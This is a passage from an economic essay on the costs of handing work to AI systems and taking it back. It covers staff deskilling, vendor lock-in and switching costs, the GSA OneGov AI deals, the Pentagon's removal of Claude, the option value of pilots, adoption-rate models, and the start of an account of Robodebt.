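Larger experiments point the same way with smaller effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the better-controlled of the two trials on fractions, one group had an AI assistant for eleven problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. This group got 71% of those three right, against 77% for people who had never had AI. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers got 65%, and those who had asked for hints got 76%. The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and pay did not depend on correct answers, so the trial shows how easily the effect appears but not how long it lasts.

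Records of real practice cover years, but they can't establish cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had made the rosters of elite contests.

Hiring juniors does not guarantee that an employer will have staff who can do the work without the system. A trainee who spends two years approving the system's draft decisions may become a reviewer without learning much about how to decide claims. A trainee who decides each claim before looking at the draft would probably learn more, but would also be slower, and the employer bought the system for speed.

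### Employers that hired people back

Some employers have cut jobs because of AI and then reversed the decision. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said that calls were in fact increasing. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and conceded that the jobs had not been redundant. The reversal took about a month, during which the staff expected to lose their jobs. It can't have cost much, because the bank could offer people the jobs they already held.

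Early in 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. According to the Associated Press report *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants …* (Bussewitz, 2026), Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that relying on the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. In June 2026 the carmaker Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not performed as expected. Ford kept the tools and credits both them and its engineers' expertise for better quality since then.

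None of the three companies appears to have published what its reversal cost. Some of the burden presumably fell on customers, who got poor service or quality, and on the people who lost their jobs. Rehired staff may also be paid less than before. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consultancy Forrester expects employers to reverse half of their AI layoffs quietly, by hiring offshore or at lower wages. This is a forecast from a firm that sells advice to employers, and no one has good figures on how common reversals are.

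These cases are evidence against the gloomiest view of delegation. An employer can take work back within a year or two if the occupation is common and other employers still train people for it. Call-centre agents learn their job fairly quickly, and Ford could promote some of its veterans from within. But Canada's payroll department, which had already lost its experienced advisors when Phoenix failed, still had a backlog nine years later. Counting reversals also makes taking work back look easier than it is, because employers that wanted their people back and could not find them have no reversal to announce.

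### If the system stays better than people

An operator might not mind losing these skills. Shops no longer train cashiers to add up long bills in their heads, and few customers would want them to. If the system decides claims better than the reviewers did, the office may never need their skills again.

Gan and Gan's model partly supports this view. In the model, an organisation uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much practice to give its staff, knowing that their skills will fade. A better checker makes practice less valuable while the checker works, so a sensible organisation provides less of it. In an illustration with made-up numbers, staff catch 86.8% of errors with the weakest checker and 99.3% with the best one. When the checker fails, staff used to the weakest one still catch 75.0%, while those used to the best one catch 21.5%.

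By those figures, the best checker would still catch more errors overall unless it was out of action about 19% of the time. This understates the checker's advantage, because it assumes that errors arrive evenly and that staff never improve during a failure. In the model, staff start retraining at once, and the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods. An operator that cares only about average performance and occasional outages can therefore let staff lose a good deal of skill, but one that must always meet a minimum standard can't. Guaranteeing that staff catch at least half of all errors during any failure raises the organisation's costs by about 15% with the best checker, and by nothing with the weaker ones. An operator that bears only a few per cent of the harm from missed errors pays for no practice.

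An outage is obvious, but a system that wrongly refuses every claimant with one illness keeps running, and somebody has to recognise that its decisions are wrong. The office's ten reviewers see only the claims that the system passes to them, which don't include wrong refusals made with high confidence. Bainbridge thought it was impossible for a person to monitor a computer that decides faster and uses more information. Tests on old claims help until the rules or the claimants change, and appeals reveal only mistakes that claimants contest. As its reviewers' skills fade, the office becomes less able to take the work back or to tell when it should, so it has weaker grounds for believing that the system is still better than people.

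Losing reviewers also makes it harder for an office to refuse a price rise. An office with 60 practised reviewers can decide the claims itself, but one with ten has to pay or find another vendor.

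## How low first prices and integration tie a buyer to a vendor

Changing vendor costs money even when another vendor's system would do the work just as well. The disability office would have to move its files, rebuild whatever depended on the old system and retrain its ten remaining reviewers. These switching costs are the part of the reversal cost that a buyer bears when it changes vendor. The old vendor can raise its price by roughly that much before the office would gain by leaving.

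### What a change of vendor involves

Suppose the office wants to leave at the end of its first five-year contract. Converting 200,000 claim files from the vendor's format and checking them costs £150,000.

The office has also written several hundred prompts, the plain-language instructions that tell the model how to treat each kind of claim, and linked them into workflows, or series of automated tasks. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, warn that software built around one model's quirks may be costly to "transplant". Rewriting and retesting the prompts costs the office £250,000, and reconnecting the payment system and the other departments that use the office's decisions costs £200,000. These costs rise when a vendor bundles its model with tools for developers, because a buyer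 that drops the model also loses the tools.

Security checks on the new system cost £50,000 and take six months. The office pays both vendors in the meantime, which adds £250,000.

Retraining staff costs the remaining £100,000. Staff who have used one model for months know which of its answers to double-check. They will keep looking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out. The office's total bill is £1 million, or two years of fees, excluding what the new mistakes cost claimants.

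### A bargain first and a high price later

Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, worked out what vendors charge when they know that buyers will find it costly to leave. In a simplified version, several identical vendors compete for the office, and the office needs the service for two five-year terms. Serving it costs a vendor *c* per term, and the office's switching cost is *x*. In the second term a rival would sell at *c*, since it has no later term in which to recover a discount. The office therefore stays as long as its own vendor charges no more than *c* + *x*. All the vendors can see this coming, so they compete for the first contract by giving up the later gain in advance. With *d* as the yearly discount rate, the prices are

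$$P_1 = c - \frac{x}{(1+d)^5}, \qquad P_2 = c + x.$$

If *c* is £2 million, *x* is £1 million and *d* is 3.5%, the office pays about £1.16 million for the first term and £3 million for the second. Over both terms, after discounting, it pays the same total as it would if switching were free, although the second price taken alone is exploitative.

Competition for new buyers returns the vendor's later gain to them only under three conditions. First, several vendors have to compete before the office commits, because a single supplier has no reason to offer a discount. Second, the first price has to have room to fall. If the switching cost were £3 million, the full discount would be £2.5 million, which is more than the service costs to provide. The vendor would have to pay the office to become a customer, and since vendors seldom do that, it would keep the difference. Third, somebody has to save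 the early discount for the later bill, which the office can't do once the finance department has taken the money out of its budget.

How much the price later rises depends on whether rivals keep offering discounts. If the office needs the service indefinitely, rivals have a reason to offer a discount in every later term to win it over. The same reasoning gives a first price of £1.16 million and later prices of about £2.16 million, so the vendor can charge only £158,000 above its costs in each later term, instead of £1 million.

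Farrell and Klemperer (2007) reviewed the research on such markets in *Coordination and Lock-In* and reached a less optimistic conclusion than this arithmetic implies. They accepted that competition for new buyers can sometimes adequately replace ordinary competition, but concluded that switching costs more often weaken competition and protect established vendors, who probably make their products incompatible too often.

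Even perfect competition of this kind does not benefit claimants. Suppose a rival offers, at the same price, a system that makes fewer wrong refusals and would save claimants £3 million over five years. Switching would cost the office £1 million, and none of the £3 million would appear in its budget, so an office that considers only its own costs will keep its current system.

### The one-dollar deals

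In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, agreed very cheap AI subscriptions under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency. Anthropic offered Claude for $1, which some reports describe as per agency and others as per user. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI by May 2026, and about 3.4 million people could use the tools.

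By September, GSA was reporting $1.4 billion in savings from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). That is $400 per employee. The total makes sense only as a comparison with list prices, because agencies had not been spending nearly that much on chatbots before. Many would presumably have bought far fewer subscriptions at the list price, so the figure overstates what taxpayers saved.

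Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the real costs of these deals would come later. She compared them with "buying-in", which section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines as offering a price below expected cost and hoping to recover the loss through expensive changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on contracts. This is close to Klemperer's two-term model. The rule does not ban low offers, but it directs contracting officers to stop vendors from recovering the loss and to seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical.

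The rule is hard to apply to AI subscriptions. A price of one dollar for a whole agency is surely below cost, but a vendor might accept the loss for publicity, or to learn how civil servants use its product, without planning to overcharge anyone. Officials' duty to stop a vendor from recovering its loss through follow-on contracts also applies only where they analyse the vendor's costs, which sellers of commercial software don't usually have to disclose.

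Tillipman thought agencies would stay with a vendor out of habit, not because they were technically unable to leave. She told a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. In her paper she wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Officials saw the programme differently. Laura Stanton of GSA argued that agencies had lost bargaining power by buying separately and that one central agreement would restore it. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he did not expect the price to stay at $1 but expected vendors to base the new one on recorded use and show their costs.

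By August 2026, a month before the deals were due to expire, agencies had spent a year building habits around the tools, but they could not look up the next price and had little public information about the new terms. Google's reseller said customers would have to renew at a price per user, and OpenAI's said the price would depend on the number of users. Anthropic's page gave no renewal terms.

The new terms turned out to be fairly generous.

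| | Price in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Half-price tokens until the end of 2028, with no access fee and no minimum spending |
| Claude | $1 per agency or user | A one-month extension to 31 October 2026, then 40% off tokens with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions, the second to 28 February 2027 |

Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and vendors charge by the token. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported the extension in mid-September, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) described the new terms in late October. Google's second extension came two days after the first had run out (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for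 Gemini*).

An agency with 10,000 employees would still go from paying $1 to paying $2 million, if the tokens its staff use would also cost $400 per person per year at list price. The agency has had the low first price in Klemperer's sequence, and something like the higher price that follows has begun.

So far, though, the sequence looks more like a working market with several suppliers than like lock-in. A vendor exploiting captive buyers would be unlikely to halve its list price for more than two years. Agencies can stop paying at any time, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum. Rivals are also still discounting, which in the model keeps later prices down. An agency that dislikes its ChatGPT bill can use Gemini for 47 cents until the end of February.

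The total bill is now more uncertain than the price per token. Wilkinson reports that the analyst firm Gartner considers token-based costs hard to predict because vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Forrester's Tracy Woo warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of spending. An agency whose staff come to depend on AI will therefore pay more each year even if the vendor never raises its price. Nobody has published figures on how much work agencies have moved between vendors since September, which would be the best evidence of whether they can switch. OpenAI's discount ends in December 2028, when agencies will have had three years, rather than one, to build on ChatGPT.

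### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

The Pentagon left its vendor Anthropic because Pentagon leaders ordered it to. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks.

The two sides disagreed over permitted uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the account in a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, but it refused.

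Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which set a deadline of 2 September.

The Pentagon says defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. Hegseth wrote that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In court, the department argued that leaving Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic says the two uses require contractual safeguards. It challenged the supply chain risk designation as arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

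In March, people who worked with the systems expected removing Claude to be slow and expensive. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the Maven Smart System, its software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, because it relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the removal because they were still using Claude to create workflows, and one agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement.

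The Pentagon's exit from Anthropic went faster than those forecasts. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of September. A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with models anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

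If Michael and Sankar are right, the Pentagon missed its deadline by a few weeks and beat the longer estimates by many months. Both had reasons to play down the trouble. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir profits from customers who want to switch between models. Neither said how much the move cost. Opinions of the new models conflict. In March one contractor called Claude the best and said xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. In September Michael said Maven's users much preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok far faster than ChatGPT or Claude. The vendors had released new versions in between, so both accounts may be accurate.

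Several things made this exit easier than most. Palantir could keep Maven and change the model inside it, which may be why the certification estimate for whole new systems proved too long. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military was using Claude much like a chatbot on top of existing software, and that it could not act on its own. OpenAI announced a contract for the classified networks within hours of the designation. The analysts who used Claude still worked there, so some could do a task by hand while they waited for a replacement. It would have been much harder to remove an agent that carried out whole tasks from an office that had dismissed the people who used to do them.

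The Pentagon could also order its staff and contractors to comply. Few buyers have that much power, and one that compared only costs might have stayed with its vendor. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake because any vendor might fall behind its competitors, a reason that holds no matter who was right in the dispute.

The courts have reached different conclusions about the two laws the department used. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She ruled that the Pentagon may choose another vendor but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising the government (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop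 it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review. The litigation was still under way in late October, when GSA agreed the new discount that lets other agencies keep buying Claude.

### If models become interchangeable

The Pentagon's experience suggests that switching costs can be low. If several vendors sell models that can do the same job, a buyer can replace one with another and keep the software around it. AI agents that write code can also do much of the rebuilding that a switch requires. An index of American software companies fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, as many people expected firms to start writing their own programs instead of renting them.

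In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) considers that expectation exaggerated but accepts part of the argument. A firm that builds its own software with AI owns the code and can take it elsewhere. It still depends on whoever supplies the model and the computing power, but Klotz considers that dependence lighter because several suppliers offer something comparable. He expects firms that keep buying finished software to become more dependent on their vendors, who are adding AI assistants and personalised features that work only in their own products and that a buyer would lose by leaving.

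Klotz also doubts that coding agents can move old systems easily, because much of what they do depends on rules that nobody wrote down. His paper is a theoretical analysis from May 2026 and doesn't measure switching costs. Coding agents have improved since then, so he may be underestimating them, but they still can't read a rule that only a former employee remembers.

In the disability office, an agent might convert the files, rewrite the prompts and reconnect the other departments for £200,000 instead of £600,000. The security checks, the six months of paying two vendors and the retraining would cost as much as before. The total switching cost would fall from £1 million to £600,000, and in the two-term model the vendor's second price would fall from £3 million to £2.6 million. The office would save more if regulators or security officials learned to approve a change of model faster.

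Cheaper switching between vendors helps an office much less if it needs people to take the work back. Recruiting and training fifty reviewers would still take nine months, and claimants would still bear £24 million of the £28 million reversal cost. A choice of vendors may even encourage the office to let its last reviewers go, reasoning that it can always buy another system if one fails. But the other vendors' models may have been trained on similar data and may wrongly refuse the same claimants.

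## What it is worth to be able to wait or turn back

The disability office could avoid most of its £28 million reversal cost if it discovered the wrong refusals before its reviewers left. But it would have to postpone its savings while it looked, and there might be nothing to find. Economists can work out when waiting is worthwhile. They call the benefit of waiting option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

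### Land, factories and the value of postponing

The idea began with wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land that nobody could later restore, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact version with two periods. A planner either develops the land (1) or preserves it (0). *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits in each period, and the second depends on something unknown, *θ*, which the planner learns just before the second period starts. The two choices are worth

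$$V(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

$$V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

where *E* means the average over all the possibilities. Development now commits the planner to development later. Preservation lets the planner learn *θ* and then pick the better use.

A planner who works only with averages would replace the last term of *V*(0) with the larger of the two average benefits. This is never higher than the correct figure and is usually lower, because it assumes the planner makes the same choice for every value of *θ*. The difference between the two figures is the option value. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" made this mistake. The result holds even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome. It is most reliable for all-or-nothing decisions and can fail when a planner chooses how much to develop.

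In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. Suppose a factory costs £1 million to build and would earn £100,000 this year. From next year it will earn either £150,000 or £50,000 a year for ever, with equal chances. The company discounts at 10%. The expected earnings are worth £1.1 million today, so building now brings an expected profit of £100,000.

If the firm waits a year, it will build only if earnings have gone up. The factory would then be worth £1.65 million, for a profit of £650,000. Since there is an even chance of this, the expected profit from waiting, discounted by a year, is £295,000, nearly three times the profit from building now. The usual test for an investment, a positive expected return, compares building now only with never building. It leaves out the option of building next year, when the firm will know whether the factory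 is worth having.

### An agency that skips a worthwhile pilot

A public agency can buy an automated system now or pilot it for a year first. Amounts are in millions of pounds, without discounting. Buying now saves 4 in the first year. With probability 0.7, the system then proves sound and saves another 16. Otherwise it proves faulty and the agency has to undo the purchase, which costs the agency 8 and other people 32. A one-year pilot that keeps the staff costs 1, saves nothing that year and shows whether the system is sound.

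| | Agency | Everyone, including the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 4 + 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 8 = 12.8 | 4 + 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 40 = 3.2 |
| Pilot first | −1 + 0.7 × 16 = 10.2 | −1 + 0.7 × 16 = 10.2 |

The agency buys now, although people as a whole would be better off by 7 if it ran the pilot. Buying now still has a positive total return, so an ordinary cost–benefit test would approve it even if the test counted every claimant's losses.

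The pilot costs 5 in total, made up of its own cost of 1 and the 4 in savings that the agency gives up. In return it removes a 30% chance of having to undo the purchase. That is worth 12 to everyone together but only 2.4 to the agency. With the symbols from the disability office's purchase (*p* for the chance of withdrawal, *R* for the reversal cost, *a* for the operator's share of it and *s* for the savings before withdrawal), and *c* for the cost of the pilot, an operator prefers the pilot when

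$$p\,aR > s + c.$$

The agency would therefore choose the pilot only if it bore more than about 16.7 of the 40, roughly twice its present share. Rules on liability or contracts could raise that share. At its present share, the agency would run the pilot only if it thought the system had more than a 62.5% chance of failing, whereas for everyone together the pilot is worth running once that chance exceeds 12.5%.

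Fisher argued that Arrow and Fisher's option value and Dixit and Pindyck's are formally the same. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished them. Arrow and Fisher's measures what learning is worth to someone who has already postponed a decision, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from postponing it. In the agency's case, suppose a faulty system bought a year late would again save 4 before its withdrawal. To people as a whole, once the year has passed, a decision made with the pilot's answer is worth 11.2 and a blind purchase is worth 0.4, so the answer is worth 10.8. Postponing the purchase is worth only 7, because the pilot costs 1 and a blind purchase loses 2.8 of its value by coming a year late, so an adviser who used 10.8 to argue for delay would be exaggerating its benefit.

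### When next year's system will be better

An operator may also wait because the technology is improving. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares a firm's options of deploying now, running a pilot, or waiting. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software and may hold investments that the paper's themes affect.

In the model, *m*₀ is the quality of the best AI today and *M* its unknown quality next period, with average *M̄*. The firm's own skill at using AI is *k*₀, and a task of importance *A* earns it *A* × skill × quality. Full deployment costs *I*, which the firm can't recover. Deploying teaches the firm *ℓ*_D in extra skill, and a pilot costs *c* and teaches it *ℓ*_P. With *δ* as the discount factor, and a few symbols changed from the paper, deploying, waiting and piloting are worth

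$$D = Ak_0m_0 - I + \delta A(k_0+\ell_D)\,[m_0+\rho(\bar M-m_0)]$$

$$W = \delta\,E[\max(Ak_0M-I,\;0)]$$

$$P = -c + \delta\,E[\max(A(k_0+\ell_P)M-I,\;0)]$$

The parameter *ρ* is modularity, the share of later improvement that a firm can add to an installed system without incurring sunk costs again. It is near 1 if the firm can switch to a new model through a settings page and near 0 if it has to rebuild its software.

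Greater uncertainty about *M* raises the value of waiting and of piloting, because the firm can decline to buy if progress disappoints. It doesn't change the value of deployment, which depends only on the average of *M*. A pilot is better than waiting when the skill it builds adds more to the value of the later decision than the pilot costs. A polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing it can use with the next model is therefore worse than waiting.

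Tewari illustrates the choice with made-up values, setting today's quality at 1.

| Expected quality next period | Modularity | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The level of modularity at which deploying draws level with the better alternative is

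$$\rho^* = \frac{\max(P,W)-D_0}{\delta A(k_0+\ell_D)(\bar M-m_0)}$$

where *D*₀ is the value of deploying a system that absorbs no improvement at all. With the values in the table, *ρ*\* is about 48% when expected quality is 1.8 and about 73% when it is 2.4. Better prospects for AI can therefore be a reason to put off buying it. This doesn't always happen, and in Tewari's own calculations the threshold falls at first as expected progress increases, then rises.

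The Pentagon's Maven software seems to have been modular in this sense, since Palantir could replace the Claude model inside it. But the equations include no cost for modularity, while in real firms it requires extra engineering and sometimes makes software slower. The model also leaves out the main problem with the disability office. The firm in the model never has to undo a deployment and harms nobody else, so its worst outcome is an outdated system.

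Tewari advises firms to decide before a pilot which results would lead them to deploy the system and which to abandon it, because a pilot without such a rule can go on costing money indefinitely. The agency needs the same rule, since a pilot protects nobody if managers will buy the system whatever the results.

### How fast a whole economy should adopt

Similar reasoning applies when thousands of organisations adopt a technology whose harms nobody yet understands. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors already using it will be unable to switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which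 might be impossible to remove even after everyone knew that they harmed learning.

Society's estimate of the chance that a disaster lies ahead, *μ*, falls with every year in which none occurs. A planner who counts all the harm should move sector *i* to the new technology once

$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{(h_i-\alpha)Q_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from switching today. *Q*_N and *Q*_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back. It is the current rate at which a disaster might strike (*μλ*), times the chance that the sector can't switch back (*η*), times the total loss in that case, which includes the output the old technology would have produced and the harm *h*ᵢ in excess of the new one's output.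 The discount rate is *r*, and *g*_N and *g*_O are the rates at which the new and old technologies improve.

A firm uses the same formula but counts only the harm it bears, so it switches sooner than the planner would. The agency made the same error when it counted 8 of the 40.

In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of getting stuck with the new technology. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Harms range from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. On the best path, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

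Those decades depend on some generous assumptions about how much society loses by waiting. In the model, the two technologies start out equally good, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting at first. At 2.6%, the new one is only about 6% better after ten years. AI already does many tasks better or much more cheaply than the old methods, which raises the left side of the formula from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the values as highly uncertain and advise caution.

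The model also gives the odd result that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. When output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of its value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it, while the damage from a disaster is assumed to grow with the technology's capabilities. The result reverses in sectors where the harm is smaller than the output. An appendix to the earlier version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), shows that it also reverses if the harm stays fixed as the technology improves.

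A government could slow adoption by taxing use of the new technology. If it can set a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected harm that firms there ignore, the tax produces the best path of adoption. A single rate for all sectors is weaker because it delays everyone without changing who goes first. For example, if a bank pays for most of its own software errors while a benefits office passes most of its errors on to claimants, the office will automate before the bank with or without a uniform tax. If the sectors that do the most harm to others also bear the most harm themselves, the order is already right and a uniform tax is enough.

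Limits by sector can change which sectors automate first. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-harm sectors adopt freely and barring high-harm sectors until a set date, when more evidence will be available. Combining such limits with a uniform tax works better than either alone. With or without the tax, the limits require the government to know roughly which sectors could do most harm. That is easier than calculating a tax for each sector, but a government that ranks the sectors wrongly will hold back useful automation and let dangerous automation through.

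### Learning by using the system

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the case where harms show up only in real use. In this two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

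Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4. A planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt it if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals the answer and the planner can reverse it, adoption is worthwhile while

$$b-\mu h+(1-\mu)b>0,$$

where *b* is the benefit, *h* the damage and *μ* the chance of harm. The first two terms are the expected result in the first period, and the last is the benefit in the second period if AI proves safe. The limit rises from 25% to 40%, because a planner who can turn back can afford to find out by trying.

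If adoption is permanent, being able to learn makes an optimistic planner more careful and a pessimistic one bolder. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, the best plan is to start with two-thirds of the economy instead of all of it. At a 28% chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt nothing, but one who can learn should start with about 43% of the economy. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans concluded that small experiments, while people can still limit the damage, are better than a pause in development.

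This is a serious objection to waiting, and it also applies to pilots too small to reveal the fault. In the agency's case, the pilot remains the better choice for everyone if it has at least about a 35% chance of revealing a fault that exists. Under Gans's rule, it would have to cover about 35% of the agency's claims to have that chance. The rule is probably too pessimistic for common faults, which a few hundred cases can expose, but a pilot covering 5% of claims might well miss a fault that affects one rare illness.

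The disability office can test a system on every claim without letting it decide any. Its reviewers would decide each claim before seeing the system's answer, and someone would then compare the two. The test would include every claimant with the rare illness, and none would be wrongly refused because of the software. It would not reveal harms caused by how people respond to automation, such as doctors rewording their letters to satisfy the system or claimants giving up on appeals. Gans similarly argues that a new social media algorithm can look harmless in the short term but change behaviour more widely once people use it.

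But operators don't always learn more from wider use. The disability office becomes less able to notice wrong decisions as its reviewers leave. Gans's model leaves out this effect. Where it is strong, an operator learns most while its staff still do the work, so a buyer who wants to learn by doing has a reason to keep its staff for a time.

A buyer can also wait and learn nothing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delay, so a delay that yields no information has none. If the agency spent a year on a pilot that could not detect a fault and then bought the system anyway, the result for everyone would be −0.6, compared with 3.2 from buying at once. A committee that defers a purchase for a year without choosing what to measure is likely to end up in much the same position. It might learn from other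 agencies' experience at no cost, but not if all the agencies are waiting for each other.

### What a year of delay costs

Waiting can cause irreversible losses too, though people often speak as if only the purchase were irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A claimant who goes without money for eleven weeks never gets those weeks back, and some claimants with serious illnesses will die before the office answers.

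The agency's sums left this out. If a year's delay costs the public *w* in longer waits, the pilot's advantage for everyone together falls from 7 to 7 − *w*. At £20 a week, a year of delay cost the disability office's claimants £7.2 million. With a queue like that, the pilot would be slightly worse overall than buying now, so buying at once would be the right decision, even for an agency that had ignored most of the reversal cost. The £20 is a guess, and at £15 the pilot would be clearly better.

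An operator can sometimes shorten the queue and keep a way back. Suppose the agency buys the system now but spends 3 to keep a core of practised staff for the first year, which cuts the cost of undoing the purchase from 40 to 10. The result for everyone is

$$4-3+0.7\times16-0.3\times10=9.2.$$

That is close to the pilot's 10.2, and better than the pilot whenever a year's delay costs the public more than 1. With the disability office's queue, the pilot would come to 3.0 and buying without the extra staff to 3.2. Whether 3 would be enough depends on the work. A small core of staff could probably rebuild a call centre, but a payroll department with thousands of unwritten rules might need to keep most of its people.

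The agency would still let the staff go. Keeping them would cost it 3. If it still bore a fifth of the reversal cost, keeping them would cut its bill for a failure from 8 to 2, an expected saving of 1.8 at a 30% chance of failure.

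## Who pays when an automated system fails or is withdrawn

In the last example, undoing the agency's purchase cost £40 million, and £32 million of that fell on people who had no say in the purchase. If they could charge the agency for their losses, it would have a reason to run the pilot first. They usually can't, and the reasons differ for the people the agency makes decisions about, its former workers, its customers, other organisations and taxpayers.

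### Robodebt

People who receive a wrong decision are usually the first to pay. The best-documented case is Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Robodebt's software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights the records covered and compared the result with those reports. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, then claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

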